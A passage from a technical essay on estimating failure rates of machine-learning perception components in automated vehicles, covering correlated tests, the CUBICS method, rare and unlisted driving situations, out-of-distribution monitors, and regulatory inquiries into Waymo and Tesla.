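| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

Past a certain point, more successful tests make the doubtful assessor less confident. In the worst case, the good system fails exactly once in 100,000 demands, so it has only a 5% chance of handling 300,000 without a failure. A bad system whose outcomes are perfectly correlated passes any number of tests 99.99% of the time. As successes accumulate, the bad system therefore becomes more probable relative to the good one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* shows confidence rising and then falling in the same way with fully specified Beta priors. It mentions that correlated successes could arise because the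 test cases are unusually easy or because the procedure for checking the answers overlooks failures.

Even a very small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken the bound on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support a 99% upper bound of 0.0047% if the results are independent. A 0.35% belief that they are positively correlated raises the bound to 10%. The bound is much lower if the system might have no faults, because a fault-free system would also pass every test. Simple reactor protection software might be fault-free, but Salako and Zhao don't expect this of automated cars that rely on machine learning.

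Surprisingly, a few failures can help, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty, though each further failure greatly increases the testing required. Machine learning components nearly always fail a few times, so the most pessimistic results are less relevant to them.

The calculation is most useful for checking how much a claim depends on the assumption that tests are independent. Its model assumes that each test is linked only to the previous one and that the link is always equally strong, but four pedestrians in one photograph have no natural order. If a small doubt about independence is enough to invalidate the claim, engineers will usually gain more from testing on separate days and checking the labels than from adding more tests of the same kind.

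### Beliefs from counts: the CUBICS method

CUBICS, which Herd and colleagues presented in August 2026, combines per-situation estimates with a running record of how often each situation occurs. It expresses both in Subjective Logic, a system for calculating with probabilities that sets aside part of the total for what the evidence leaves open. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the opinion that a component works correctly has three parts:

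belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

The weight *W* is normally 2. The expected success rate is the belief plus a share *a* of the uncertainty, where *a* is the success rate assumed before seeing any evidence, usually 0.5. With these values, the opinion is equivalent to the Beta distribution obtained by updating a Beta(1, 1) prior. For the invented detector in fog, belief is 95/102 = 0.931, disbelief is 0.049 and uncertainty is 0.020, so the expected success rate is 94.1%.

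The uncertainty depends only on the number of demands, not on how many of them failed. It is not the width of an interval, so a bound still has to come from the Beta distribution. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, from Fraunhofer IKS, where all three researchers work, gives an example. A network recognized 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%, and the article recommends a more cautious figure of 96%, the lower end of the 95% interval. Also allowing for uncertainty about how well the network's confidence scores match its accuracy lowers the figure to about 95%.

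CUBICS gives the component a contract for each situation. The contract's assumption is an opinion about which situation the car is in, and its guarantee is an opinion about whether the component works correctly there. The method obtains the assumption by multiplying separate opinions about conditions such as rain, wind and time of day. This treats the conditions as independent, although some, such as rain and darkness, may not be.

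When the car's situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each outcome among the possible situations. If a failure has an 80% chance of belonging to one situation and a 20% chance of belonging to another, CUBICS adds 0.8 failures to the first situation's record and 0.2 to the second's. Finally, it weights each guarantee by the probability of its situation and combines them into one "marginal" guarantee for the component.

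Herd and colleagues first tried the method in a simulation with eight situations, which were the combinations of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. Each had a known failure rate, and the program started with almost no information. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates settled near the true rates, with wider distributions for the rarer situations. Any correct Beta calculation would produce this result. The simulation gave the program the correct situation every time, so the test checked the software but not the division of outcomes between situations.

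### A test on street scenes

The second study used the object detector YOLOv12-Large and images from BDD100K. Herd and colleagues trained the detector for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and counted each labelled person as one trial.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
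| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The 22 people behind the figure for fog may all have been in the same photograph. Herd and colleagues describe their test data as the standard validation set of 10,000 images, and according to Becker and colleagues, only one image in that set shows fog at dawn or dusk. If the 22 people were separate trials, a 95% interval for the share found would run from 8% to 45%, entirely below the pooled 65%, but people in one photograph are not separate trials.

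This isn't certain, because the two papers' counts don't match. Becker and colleagues found about 12,800 people in 9,087 of the 10,000 images, while Herd and colleagues report 24,650 in total. But even the full labelled collection of almost 80,000 images has only 16 of fog at dawn or dusk, so the result is a very weak estimate of the failure rate, though it is a good reason to collect more such images.

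Herd and colleagues say the uncertainty of 0.083 honestly reflects how little evidence there is, but it is based on the number of people, not the number of images. For trucks on foggy nights, they had a single case, a miss, which gave an uncertainty of 0.667 and an expected share found of 33%. If the single photograph of fog at dawn counts as one observation, the uncertainty there should also be 0.667. The drop on rainy nights has better support, with 375 people and, in the standard validation set, 286 images.

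The choice of prior had little effect where data were plentiful. Raising the assumed starting rate *a* from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the clear-day estimate from 64.99% to 65.03% and the fog estimate from 21.7% to 28.3%. *W* was 2 throughout, so the prior never counted for more than two observations.

### Why the uncertainty grew twenty-one times

The marginal guarantee has the same expected value as the pooled estimate, 65.3%, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large. Herd and colleagues conclude that pooling hides uncertainty and that the marginal guarantee is better calibrated. The equal expected values show little, because weighting by each situation's share of the test demands makes the weighted sum equal to all successes divided by all demands.

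A short calculation, which the paper doesn't contain, suggests that the factor of 21 mostly reflects the number of situations. Suppose *N* demands fall into *K* situations, with *n*ᵢ demands in situation *i*. When the shares are well known, the marginal uncertainty is close to the weighted average of the separate uncertainties:

sum of (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × *W*/(*n*ᵢ + *W*) ≈ *K* × *W*/*N*

The pooled uncertainty is *W*/(*N* + *W*), or about *W*/*N*, so the ratio of the two is about *K*. Each situation with plenty of data adds nearly 1 to the ratio, and a situation with only one demand adds one third.

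For example, suppose a detector has the same failure rate everywhere, and engineers sort 20,000 demands into ten equal groups by the last digit of the file name. The marginal uncertainty is then ten times the pooled value, even though the digit is unrelated to performance. With twenty equal groups, it would be twenty times the pooled value.

The published ratios fit this explanation well. The validation images counted by Becker and colleagues cover 24 combinations of weather and time of day, including undefined ones. The ratio is 24.6 for cars, 21.4 for people, 21.0 for trucks and 15.2 for bikes. Cars are the most common of the four and bikes the rarest, so cars should appear in the most combinations. If the ratio measured a lack of data, bikes should have the highest ratio, but they have the lowest. However, Herd and colleagues name only five kinds of weather, which would make 15 combinations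 with three times of day. Uncertainty about the shares would then have to explain the rest.

The averaging overstates the uncertainty because errors in different situations partly cancel. Uncertainty in Subjective Logic shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, as a variance does, and the variance of a weighted sum uses the squares of the weights, so averaging with the plain weights leaves out the cancellation. Read as a Beta distribution, the marginal guarantee for people has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, as if the study had tested about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The pooled estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. That is probably too small because several people can appear in the same image, but the right correction depends on how the images were collected, not on the number of cells.

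### When the situation is uncertain

Herd and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels. They moved up to half of the clear-day results into other situations, and the estimates there became more optimistic. They report that uncertainty increases as more results move, and that mislabelling mainly reduces the benefit of separate estimates without causing false precision.

The paper's formulas give a different result for fog at dawn or dusk. Wrongly labelling 1% of the clear-day cases as this kind of fog adds about 42 people to the group, of whom the detector found 65%. The expected share found in fog then rises from 25% to 51%. The uncertainty has to fall, in this case from 0.083 to 0.030, because adding cases always increases the denominator. In a rare situation, a few wrong labels therefore make the estimate too favourable and make it seem more certain.

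Dividing each outcome between situations causes a similar error, even when the probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a detector fails on 20% of demands in fog and 1% otherwise, and the car has a simple fog sensor:

| Sensor reading | Demands | Share really in fog | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murky | 10,000 | 80% | 1,620 |
| Clear | 90,000 | 2% | 1,242 |

The CUBICS rule assigns fog 80% of the first group's failures and 2% of the second's, about 1,321 in all, and the correct number of demands, 9,800. It therefore estimates a failure rate of 13.5% in fog, where the true rate is 20%, and 1.7% in clear conditions, where the true rate is 1%. Each estimate is a weighted average of the two true rates, so the estimates are always closer together than the true rates are. If the sensor carried no information, both would equal the pooled rate. More data would not correct this error, and the 95%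 bound for fog would be about 14%, well below the true rate.

The rule goes wrong because it assigns each demand to a situation without using the outcome. Failures are twenty times as likely in fog, so a failure with a murky reading raises the probability of fog from 80% to 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.01), or 98.8%. A latent-class estimate takes the outcome into account. It starts from provisional failure rates, divides the successes and failures between the situations according to the updated probabilities, computes new rates, and repeats until the rates settle. Starting from the CUBICS figures, one round raises the estimated failure rate in fog from 13.5% to 17.7%, and further rounds bring it to 20%.

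With two readings and two situations, engineers can also solve two equations. The failure rate is 16.2% among murky readings and 1.38% among clear ones. Writing *f* for the rate in fog and *c* for the rate otherwise,

0.8*f* + 0.2*c* = 0.162

0.02*f* + 0.98*c* = 0.0138

which gives *f* = 20% and *c* = 1%. Both methods require correct probabilities for each reading. They also assume that, within fog, the reading is unrelated to whether the detector fails. Thick fog may break this assumption by making both a murky reading and a miss more likely. Engineers should check the method on a sample of recordings that people have labelled by hand.

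None of the published experiments tested how CUBICS divides uncertain outcomes. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that wrong image labels distort the estimates, and they list several other limits. The method gives a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same weight as one close to the car. It also never reduces the weight of old results, even if performance drifts. Failures may cluster in conditions that the cells don't separate, such as dark clothing at night, and a realistic list of conditions would leave many cells with almost no data. Herd and colleagues have not yet tried linking the contracts of several components. The marginal guarantee also assumes that the list of situations is complete, so it doesn't account for conditions that nobody has encountered or thought of.

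## Handling situations that are rare or have never been seen

Some situations on the engineers' list have little data, such as fog, with 100 demands. Others, which might include freezing fog, have none. In both cases the engineers know what to look for, and the difficulty is mostly cost. A car will also meet situations that nobody listed, such as a pedestrian carrying a large mirror across the road. Engineers can't test these in advance, but they can estimate how often unlisted situations will occur.

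### What a rare situation costs

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 0.1% of pedestrians in fog takes 2,995 demands in fog without a miss. If 0.1% of all demands occur in fog, engineers who simply drive and record will need about 3 million demands to collect that many. A detector whose true failure rate is half the target needs about 19,400 demands in fog to have an 80% chance of passing (last column of the table).

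| Situation's share of demands | Ordinary demands, no misses allowed | Ordinary demands, 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | 194,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 | 1.9 million |
| 0.1% | 3 million | 19 million |
| 0.01% | 30 million | 194 million |

At eight pedestrians per mile, encountering 3 million demands takes 375,000 miles of driving. Pedestrians who appear in the same fog are not independent trials, and accounting for this with a design effect of 2.5 would raise the distance to about 940,000 miles. The hypothetical detector, which misses 5% of pedestrians in fog, would fail the test no matter how far it was driven.

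For a listed situation with no data, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 100%, but this may have little effect on the overall rate. If freezing fog accounts for 0.01% of demands, it can add at most 0.01 percentage points, even if the detector misses everyone in it. For ordinary fog, the 10.2% bound multiplied by its 0.1% share of demands also gives about 0.01 points. The expensive test is necessary only if the safety case makes a claim about fog itself, as it normally must when fog is inside the operational design domain.

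### Going out to find it

One remedy is to drive where the situation is common. In a valley where 5% of morning demands occur in fog, 60,000 morning demands would yield 3,000 in fog, which would otherwise take 3 million demands to collect. The resulting estimate applies to morning fog on that valley's roads. If fog elsewhere is thicker or comes at night, the estimate may be too low there, and collecting more morning data in the valley won't correct it.

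Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how targeted data collection can fall short. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin school district lent the company a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers in early December 2025. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. The district's representative said two or three more violations followed. The Independent quotes Waymo as saying that the joint work covered various light patterns and conditions, and that its performance had materially improved.

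The session was for collecting data and could not have established a low failure rate. If each bus counts as one independent trial, seven successes give an upper bound of 35% on the failure rate. A parking lot also lacks the traffic and children that surround a bus on the street. On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports the agency's finding that most incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy.

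The National Transportation Safety Board opened a separate investigation in January 2026. According to School Bus Fleet, six vehicles, including a Waymo car, passed the same stopped bus on 12 January. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. These figures can't give a failure rate without the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. Citations also leave out violations that nobody noticed.

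### Testing the parts separately

Engineers can sometimes reduce the amount of data they need by counting the failures of each sensor instead of waiting for the whole car to fail. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. The paper uses the term "Approval Trap" for the attempt to prove safety by driving the finished car.

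In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, which gives estimated failure rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same figure, a hundred times as many.

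The example starts by assuming that the sensors fail independently, but a rare situation can make this false. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog, where each sensor misses half the pedestrians. At least two sensors then miss the pedestrian in half of the foggy encounters, which adds 0.05 percentage points to the car's overall failure rate, about 45 times the calculated figure. The test results would hardly show this, because fog would cause an average of only half a miss per sensor in 1,000 encounters, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 encounters include no fog at all. Engineers therefore have to check independence within each situation, and for rare situations this requires the data they were trying to avoid collecting.

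### Simulated demands and the gap to reality

A simulator can produce 10,000 encounters with pedestrians in fog overnight, but it measures the failure rate in simulated fog. More runs reduce the statistical error in that rate, but not the difference between it and the rate in real fog. Engineers can measure that difference by recreating real demands in the simulator and comparing the outcomes one by one.

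For example, the invented detector misses 30 of 10,000 simulated pedestrians in fog, or 0.3%. The engineers then recreate the 100 real fog demands in the simulator. It reproduces one of the five real misses and adds no others, so the real failure rate on these demands is 4 percentage points higher than the simulated one. The corrected estimate is 0.3% + 4% = 4.3%, with a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 5% and a standard error of 2.2 points from the 100 real demands alone. The simulation improves the precision about as much as two dozen more real pedestrians would.

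A simulator that reproduced the same misses on the same demands would be far more useful. Agreement between the two averages isn't enough, because a simulator can match the real failure rate even if its failures have different causes from the real ones, and its estimate can then be wrong as soon as the detector or the fog changes.

### Importance sampling

Within a simulator, engineers can also choose which demands to generate. Importance sampling generates difficult ones more often than they occur in operation and then gives each a weight to undo the distortion:

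*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × sum of *w*(*x*) over the demands that failed

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of demand *x* in operation, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test. In the next example, an improved detector fails on just under 0.1% of demands in fog, and nearly all of these failures occur in thick fog. The engineers run 3,000 simulated demands, half in thick fog and half in thin fog.

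| | Share in operation | Share in test | Weight | Failure rate | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 4.5% | 67.5 |
| Thin fog | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 0.01% | 0.15 |

The expected estimate is (67.5 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 1.96)/3,000, or 0.0998%, which is the correct rate. Its standard error is about 0.028 percentage points, compared with 0.058 for 3,000 demands sampled in their natural proportions. Reaching the same precision with natural proportions would take about 13,000 demands.

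The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Most tests contain no misses in thin fog, but one miss there counts 49 times as much as one in thick fog. If the failure rate in thin fog were 0.05%, perhaps because of glare from headlamps, a test would still have a 47% chance of containing no thin-fog misses. The estimated overall rate would then be about 0.09%, with an apparent standard error of 0.011 percentage points, while the true rate would be 0.139%. A separate exact bound for thin fog would show this uncertainty, since 1,500 demands without a miss cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 0.2%.

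The weights also depend on the real frequencies, which form their numerators. If the weights assume that thick fog makes up 2% of foggy demands when it actually makes up 4%, the estimate is too low by almost half. Weighting also can't account for a kind of demand the simulator never generates, such as one with ice on the lens.

### Borrowing from similar situations

A hierarchical model treats the failure rates in different situations as draws from a common distribution, so data from situations with many observations inform the estimates for those with few. The model pulls each estimate towards the average, an effect called shrinkage, which is strongest where data are scarce.

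For the invented detector, the rates on clear days, on clear nights and in rain at night are 0.05%, 0.3% and 2%. They have a mean of 0.78% and a standard deviation of 1.06 percentage points. The Beta distribution with that mean and spread has parameters of about 0.53 and 67.5, which carry the weight of 68 imagined demands. Adding the 5 misses and 95 successes in fog gives

(0.53 + 5) / (68 + 100) = 3.3%

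The 95% upper limit falls from 10.2% to 5.8%. Fog looks safer only because the detector works better in other weather. A simple fit that includes fog when estimating the common distribution relies less on data from other weather and gives 4.2%, which is still below the observed 5%.

If the true failure rate in fog were 7%, the exact bound would be too low in at most 5% of tests, while the borrowed limit from the first fit would be too low in 44%. Shrinkage usually reduces the average error over many situations, which is why it is popular for ranking schools or hospitals. In a safety case, the worst situation matters more than the average, and shrinkage underestimates the failure rate there.

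Regression estimates how the failure rate changes with a measured condition, such as visibility, instead of pooling data across named situations. For example, a detector might miss 0.1% of pedestrians when visibility is 400 metres and 0.4% when it is 200. If each halving of visibility multiplies the odds of a miss by four, the model predicts 1.6% at 100 metres and about 6% at 50. But a car at 80 km/h needs a little over 50 metres to stop. If a failure means not seeing the pedestrian in time to stop, the true rate at 50 metres is close to 100%, and the data from clearer conditions would not reveal the jump. Regression can estimate the failure rate in a situation with no data only by assuming that the fitted curve continues there.

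Engineers can conservatively borrow evidence from a harder situation for an easier one. If the detector has met its target in thick fog, they can use the same bound for thin fog, provided they can defend the claim that thin fog is no harder. They still need to check that claim against a few real demands in thin fog, because conditions that are easier for a person aren't always easier for a network.

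### Estimating the share of unlisted kinds

None of these methods helps with a situation that nobody thought of. The number of kinds that have appeared exactly once does contain some information about those still to come. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the estimate while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts:

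chance that the next demand is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of demands)

The chance that the next demand is of a new kind can be estimated as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by *n*, the number of recorded demands. This works because a recorded demand would have been new if it had come last only when its kind appears nowhere else in the record, and the formula gives the share of demands for which that is true. Strictly, it estimates the chance of a new kind after *n* − 1 demands, so it is very slightly too high for the next one. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this chance the missing probability mass and notes that simple relative frequencies set it to zero, because they divide all the probability among the kinds already seen.

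If engineers sort 10,000 pedestrian demands into kinds, such as a person pushing a bicycle or a person under an umbrella, and 12 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next demand is of a new kind is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. If the safety case counts every new kind as a failure, new kinds alone put the estimated failure rate above a target of 0.1%, even if the detector never fails on the kinds already seen.

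A common approximation for the estimate's standard error is the square root of (kinds seen once + 2 × kinds seen twice), divided by *n*. If eight kinds appeared twice, the standard error is 0.053 percentage points and the approximate 95% upper bound is 0.21%.

Counting every new kind as a failure is pessimistic, since a good detector will recognize many pedestrians of kinds it has never seen. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies the same reasoning to fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. If no input has yet exposed a vulnerability, the first one that does will belong to a new kind, so the chance that the next input is of a new kind is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a vulnerability. A pedestrian detector has already failed in familiar ways, so the limit covers only the failures that come from new kinds, and the familiar failures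 still need their own estimates.

### When the estimate holds

The Good-Turing estimate requires independent demands drawn from the operational profile, and driving data rarely meet this condition. If a car records ten pedestrians at one unusual roadworks closure, that kind of scene counts as seen ten times rather than once. A log full of such clusters can contain no kinds seen only once, even when many kinds are missing from it. Counting the number of drives on which each kind appears reduces the problem. If 12 kinds each appeared on only one of 400 drives, the expected number of new kinds on the next drive is about 0.03.

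Engineers also break the condition when they send their cars looking for new situations. Fuzzers have the same bias, because they generate variations on inputs that have already led to new program behaviour. Böhme tested the estimators on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found that, despite this bias, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But they still apply only to what the fuzzer will generate next. Likewise, an estimate based on a test team's routes applies to what the team will meet next, and is a poor guide to what customers will meet.

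Labelling errors can inflate the figure. If one demand in 1,000 gets a garbled description that matches nothing else, 10,000 demands produce ten false singletons, nearly as many as the 12 in the example.

The result also depends on how finely the engineers describe each kind of situation. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from kinds never seen to kinds seen fewer than some chosen number of times. They used recordings from wearable motion sensors, cut into windows of a few seconds. In one public dataset, they sorted 1,533 windows into 14 kinds by activity alone, 44 when they added the sensor's tilt, and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. The share of windows in rarely seen kinds rose with each addition. With a still finer description of another set of recordings, about 95% of the data fell into kinds seen fewer than five times.

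Pal and colleagues found the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose how finely to divide the motion data, and a different choice would have changed the figure. They also estimated each state's probability as its share of the sample, so a state that never appeared gets a probability of zero. The published percentages therefore include only thinly covered states that appeared in the sample, and omit the unseen states that the Good-Turing formula is meant to estimate. In the public dataset, each five-second window also shares half its data with the next, so the windows are far from independent.

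### Saturation in driving data

Researchers in automated driving more often ask whether a collection of scenarios is complete. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) took three-second scenes from drone recordings of German motorways and trained a network to sort them into categories. They then added a hypothetical category with a chosen frequency and simulated how many scenes someone would have to collect to be 95% confident of seeing every category at least once. The second column gives the number needed to see the extra category alone, calculated from the formula for failure-free demands.

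| Frequency of the extra category | Extra category alone | With 64 known categories | With 128 | With 253 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Roßberg and colleagues conclude that finer categories require more data, contrary to an earlier study that found the number of categories irrelevant. Judging by the table, both can be right because the rarest category, known or imagined, determines how much data is needed. The jump from 3,853 to 29,986 is what one would expect if one of the 128 known categories occurred only once among the 9,841 training scenes. In the last row, the extra category is rarer than all the others, so the number of known categories hardly matters.

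This kind of completeness is weak evidence about the total share of unlisted situations. Imagine 1,000 unlisted kinds of situation, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, together making up 1% of driving. A collection of 30,000 scenes would pass the test for categories as rare as 1 in 10,000, but about three quarters of the unlisted kinds would still be missing, and 0.74% of future scenes would belong to them. About 222 of the kinds would have appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing share would be 222/30,000, which is also 0.74%.

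The motorway study could not have found such kinds of scene anyway, because its network assigns every scene, however strange, to the nearest existing category. The researchers also balanced the data to contain equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and cars staying in lane, so the frequencies differ from those on a real motorway.

Rule-based categories avoid forcing a scene into the wrong group, but each added yes/no feature doubles the number of categories. In a small example, *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) combines three features into eight categories, only one of which was observed. Arranging the features in a tree removes impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a road with a single lane. Some of the remaining unobserved categories may be very rare in traffic and others fairly common, but a coverage percentage counts them equally.

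A different measure concerns variation within a known activity, such as how hard cars brake. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) estimate the distribution of such parameters from recordings and calculate the estimate's expected squared error, which shrinks as more recordings are added. Data collection can stop when the error is small enough. However, the error depends mostly on common values, so it can be small even when the recordings contain almost no extreme braking. De Gelder and colleagues leave the question of whether the scenario classes are complete to later work.

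Companies can also find more rare scenes by pooling their data. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a European project, SUNRISE, that links separate scenario databases through a common interface. The combined collection should contain more kinds of scene than any single database, but how often each kind appears depends on what each owner chose to store, so the Good-Turing formula doesn't apply.

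There may also be too many rare kinds to collect. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* warns that if hazardous events have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown ones before release may be too expensive. For instance, if each tenfold increase in data only halves the share of demands that are of a new kind, reducing that share from 0.12% to 0.015% takes 10 million demands instead of 10,000.

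### Charging out-of-scope operation as failure

Some demands will arise outside the operational design domain altogether. Kläs and colleagues include them in the failure rate with a simple worst-case assumption. Write *f* for the component's failure rate inside its domain, *u* for the share of demands that arise outside it, and *g* for the failure rate there. Then

overall failure rate = *f*(1 − *u*) + *gu*

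Nobody can sample fairly from everything outside the domain, so *g* has no usable estimate. Kläs and colleagues set it to 1, which counts every out-of-scope demand as a failure:

overall failure rate ≤ *f*(1 − *u*) + *u*

For their stop-sign detector the target is 0.2%, and they assume that 0.05% of use is out of scope. The component's own failure rate must then satisfy

*f* ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

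or about 0.15%. In a test on 100,000 images at 99.99% confidence, this cuts the number of misses the detector may make from 148 to about 105.

The out-of-scope share usually can't be estimated from statistics alone. Kläs and colleagues estimate it from fleet locations, recorded images and the rate at which road signs have changed, and use deliberately pessimistic expert estimates where data are lacking. They also increase the share over time, because the test data become less representative as conditions change. Once the share reaches 0.2%, even a perfect component would miss the target.

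An assessor who is willing to count unlisted kinds of situation inside the domain as failures too can include them in the same term. Adding the 0.12% from the Good-Turing example to the 0.05% leaves only 0.03% of the original 0.2% for familiar situations. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes about 10,000 demands without a miss, compared with 1,500 for 0.2%.

The formula also shows why removing a difficult situation from the operational design domain doesn't necessarily lower the overall failure rate. The invented detector fails on 5% of demands in fog, and fog makes up 0.1% of all demands, so it adds 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate. If the engineers exclude fog but the car keeps driving into it, every fog demand counts as a failure, and fog adds 0.1 percentage points, twenty times as much. In this calculation, the exclusion lowers the overall rate only if the car recognizes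 more than 95% of its fog demands as out of scope and responds safely.

### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

Many systems include a monitor meant to detect situations that the machine learning component may not handle reliably. Some monitors check a simple fact, such as a car's position or the amount of light. Others score how unusual an image is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score can be based on the network's confidence, for example, or on the distance between its internal representation of the image and those of the training images.

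Engineers can measure how well a position check works. Kläs and colleagues assume that driving outside Germany makes up half of the out-of-scope use, and that satellite positioning catches 99% of it. The check then removes 49.5% of the out-of-scope term, which raises the component's allowance from 0.15% to about 0.175% if everything else stays the same.

Kläs and colleagues don't estimate what share of unfamiliar conditions the more advanced monitors will catch, because engineers have no representative sample of those conditions. Engineers can measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm on familiar images, and can compare two monitors on a chosen set of unfamiliar ones. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these monitors as a last line of defence outside the quantitative argument.

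Engineers can partly test the monitor by treating each known situation in turn as unknown. For example, they can build it without any fog images and check whether it flags fog. If it flags 18 of 20 situations left out in this way, the upper bound on the share it misses is 28%. This bound assumes that future unknown situations resemble a random draw from the same list, which is optimistic.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras, includes software meant to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examined nine crashes, one of them fatal. In these crashes, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software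 might have affected three of the nine.

These cases show that a monitor can miss ordinary conditions as well as rare ones. They can't be used to calculate its miss rate, because a timely warning usually prevents the crash that would have brought the case to NHTSA's attention. NHTSA also says that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so the number of misses is uncertain too.

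NHTSA has since asked Tesla for much of the information a per-situation estimate would need. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, requests the system's maximum detection distance separately for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognize an obscurant after it appears. The agency also asks which conditions of reduced visibility the system cannot recognize, which Tesla can answer only for conditions it has already identified.

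## Combining the situations into one bound

The weighted sum of the per-situation estimates gives the overall failure rate, but a safety case also needs an upper bound on that rate. How to calculate the bound depends on whether the component failed in testing and how well the engineers know the operational profile.

### The variance of the weighted sum

Situation *i* has an expected share *w*ᵢ and an expected failure rate *m*ᵢ, and the variance of that rate is *v*ᵢ. If errors in the shares are unrelated to errors in the rates, the expected overall rate *M* is the sum of *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ.

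Adams (1996), in *Total variance approach to software reliability estimation*, proposed confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the profile. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, built on this by modelling the shares with a Dirichlet distribution and each rate with an independent Beta distribution. The variance of the overall rate then has three parts. *A* is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, which is roughly the number of independent demands behind the profile.

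from the rates: sum of *w*ᵢ²*v*ᵢ

from the shares: (sum of *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ² − *M*²) / (*A* + 1)

from both together: (sum of *w*ᵢ(1 − *w*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ) / (*A* + 1)

The weights in the top line are squared because errors in different situations partly cancel. The CUBICS marginal guarantee does not account for this cancellation. The middle line is zero if the component fails equally often in every situation, since the mix of situations then doesn't affect the overall failure rate.

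The invented detector has an overall failure rate of 0.86% in the second city, where clear days, clear nights, rain at night and fog make up 40%, 30%, 25% and 5% of demands. The table shows how the variance depends on the number of logged demands used to estimate those shares.

| Part of the variance (in millionths) | Shares from 100 demands | Shares from 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | 1.46 | 1.46 |
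| Shares | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Both together | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Standard error of the overall rate | 0.18 points | 0.13 points |

With 1,000 independent demands in the log, a longer log would barely reduce the standard error. Even if each situation's share were known exactly, the standard error would still be 0.12 points. Fog accounts for more than 80% of the remaining variance because its failure rate comes from only 100 demands. Another 300 demands in fog would reduce the standard error to 0.08 points, while 300 more on clear days would barely change it.

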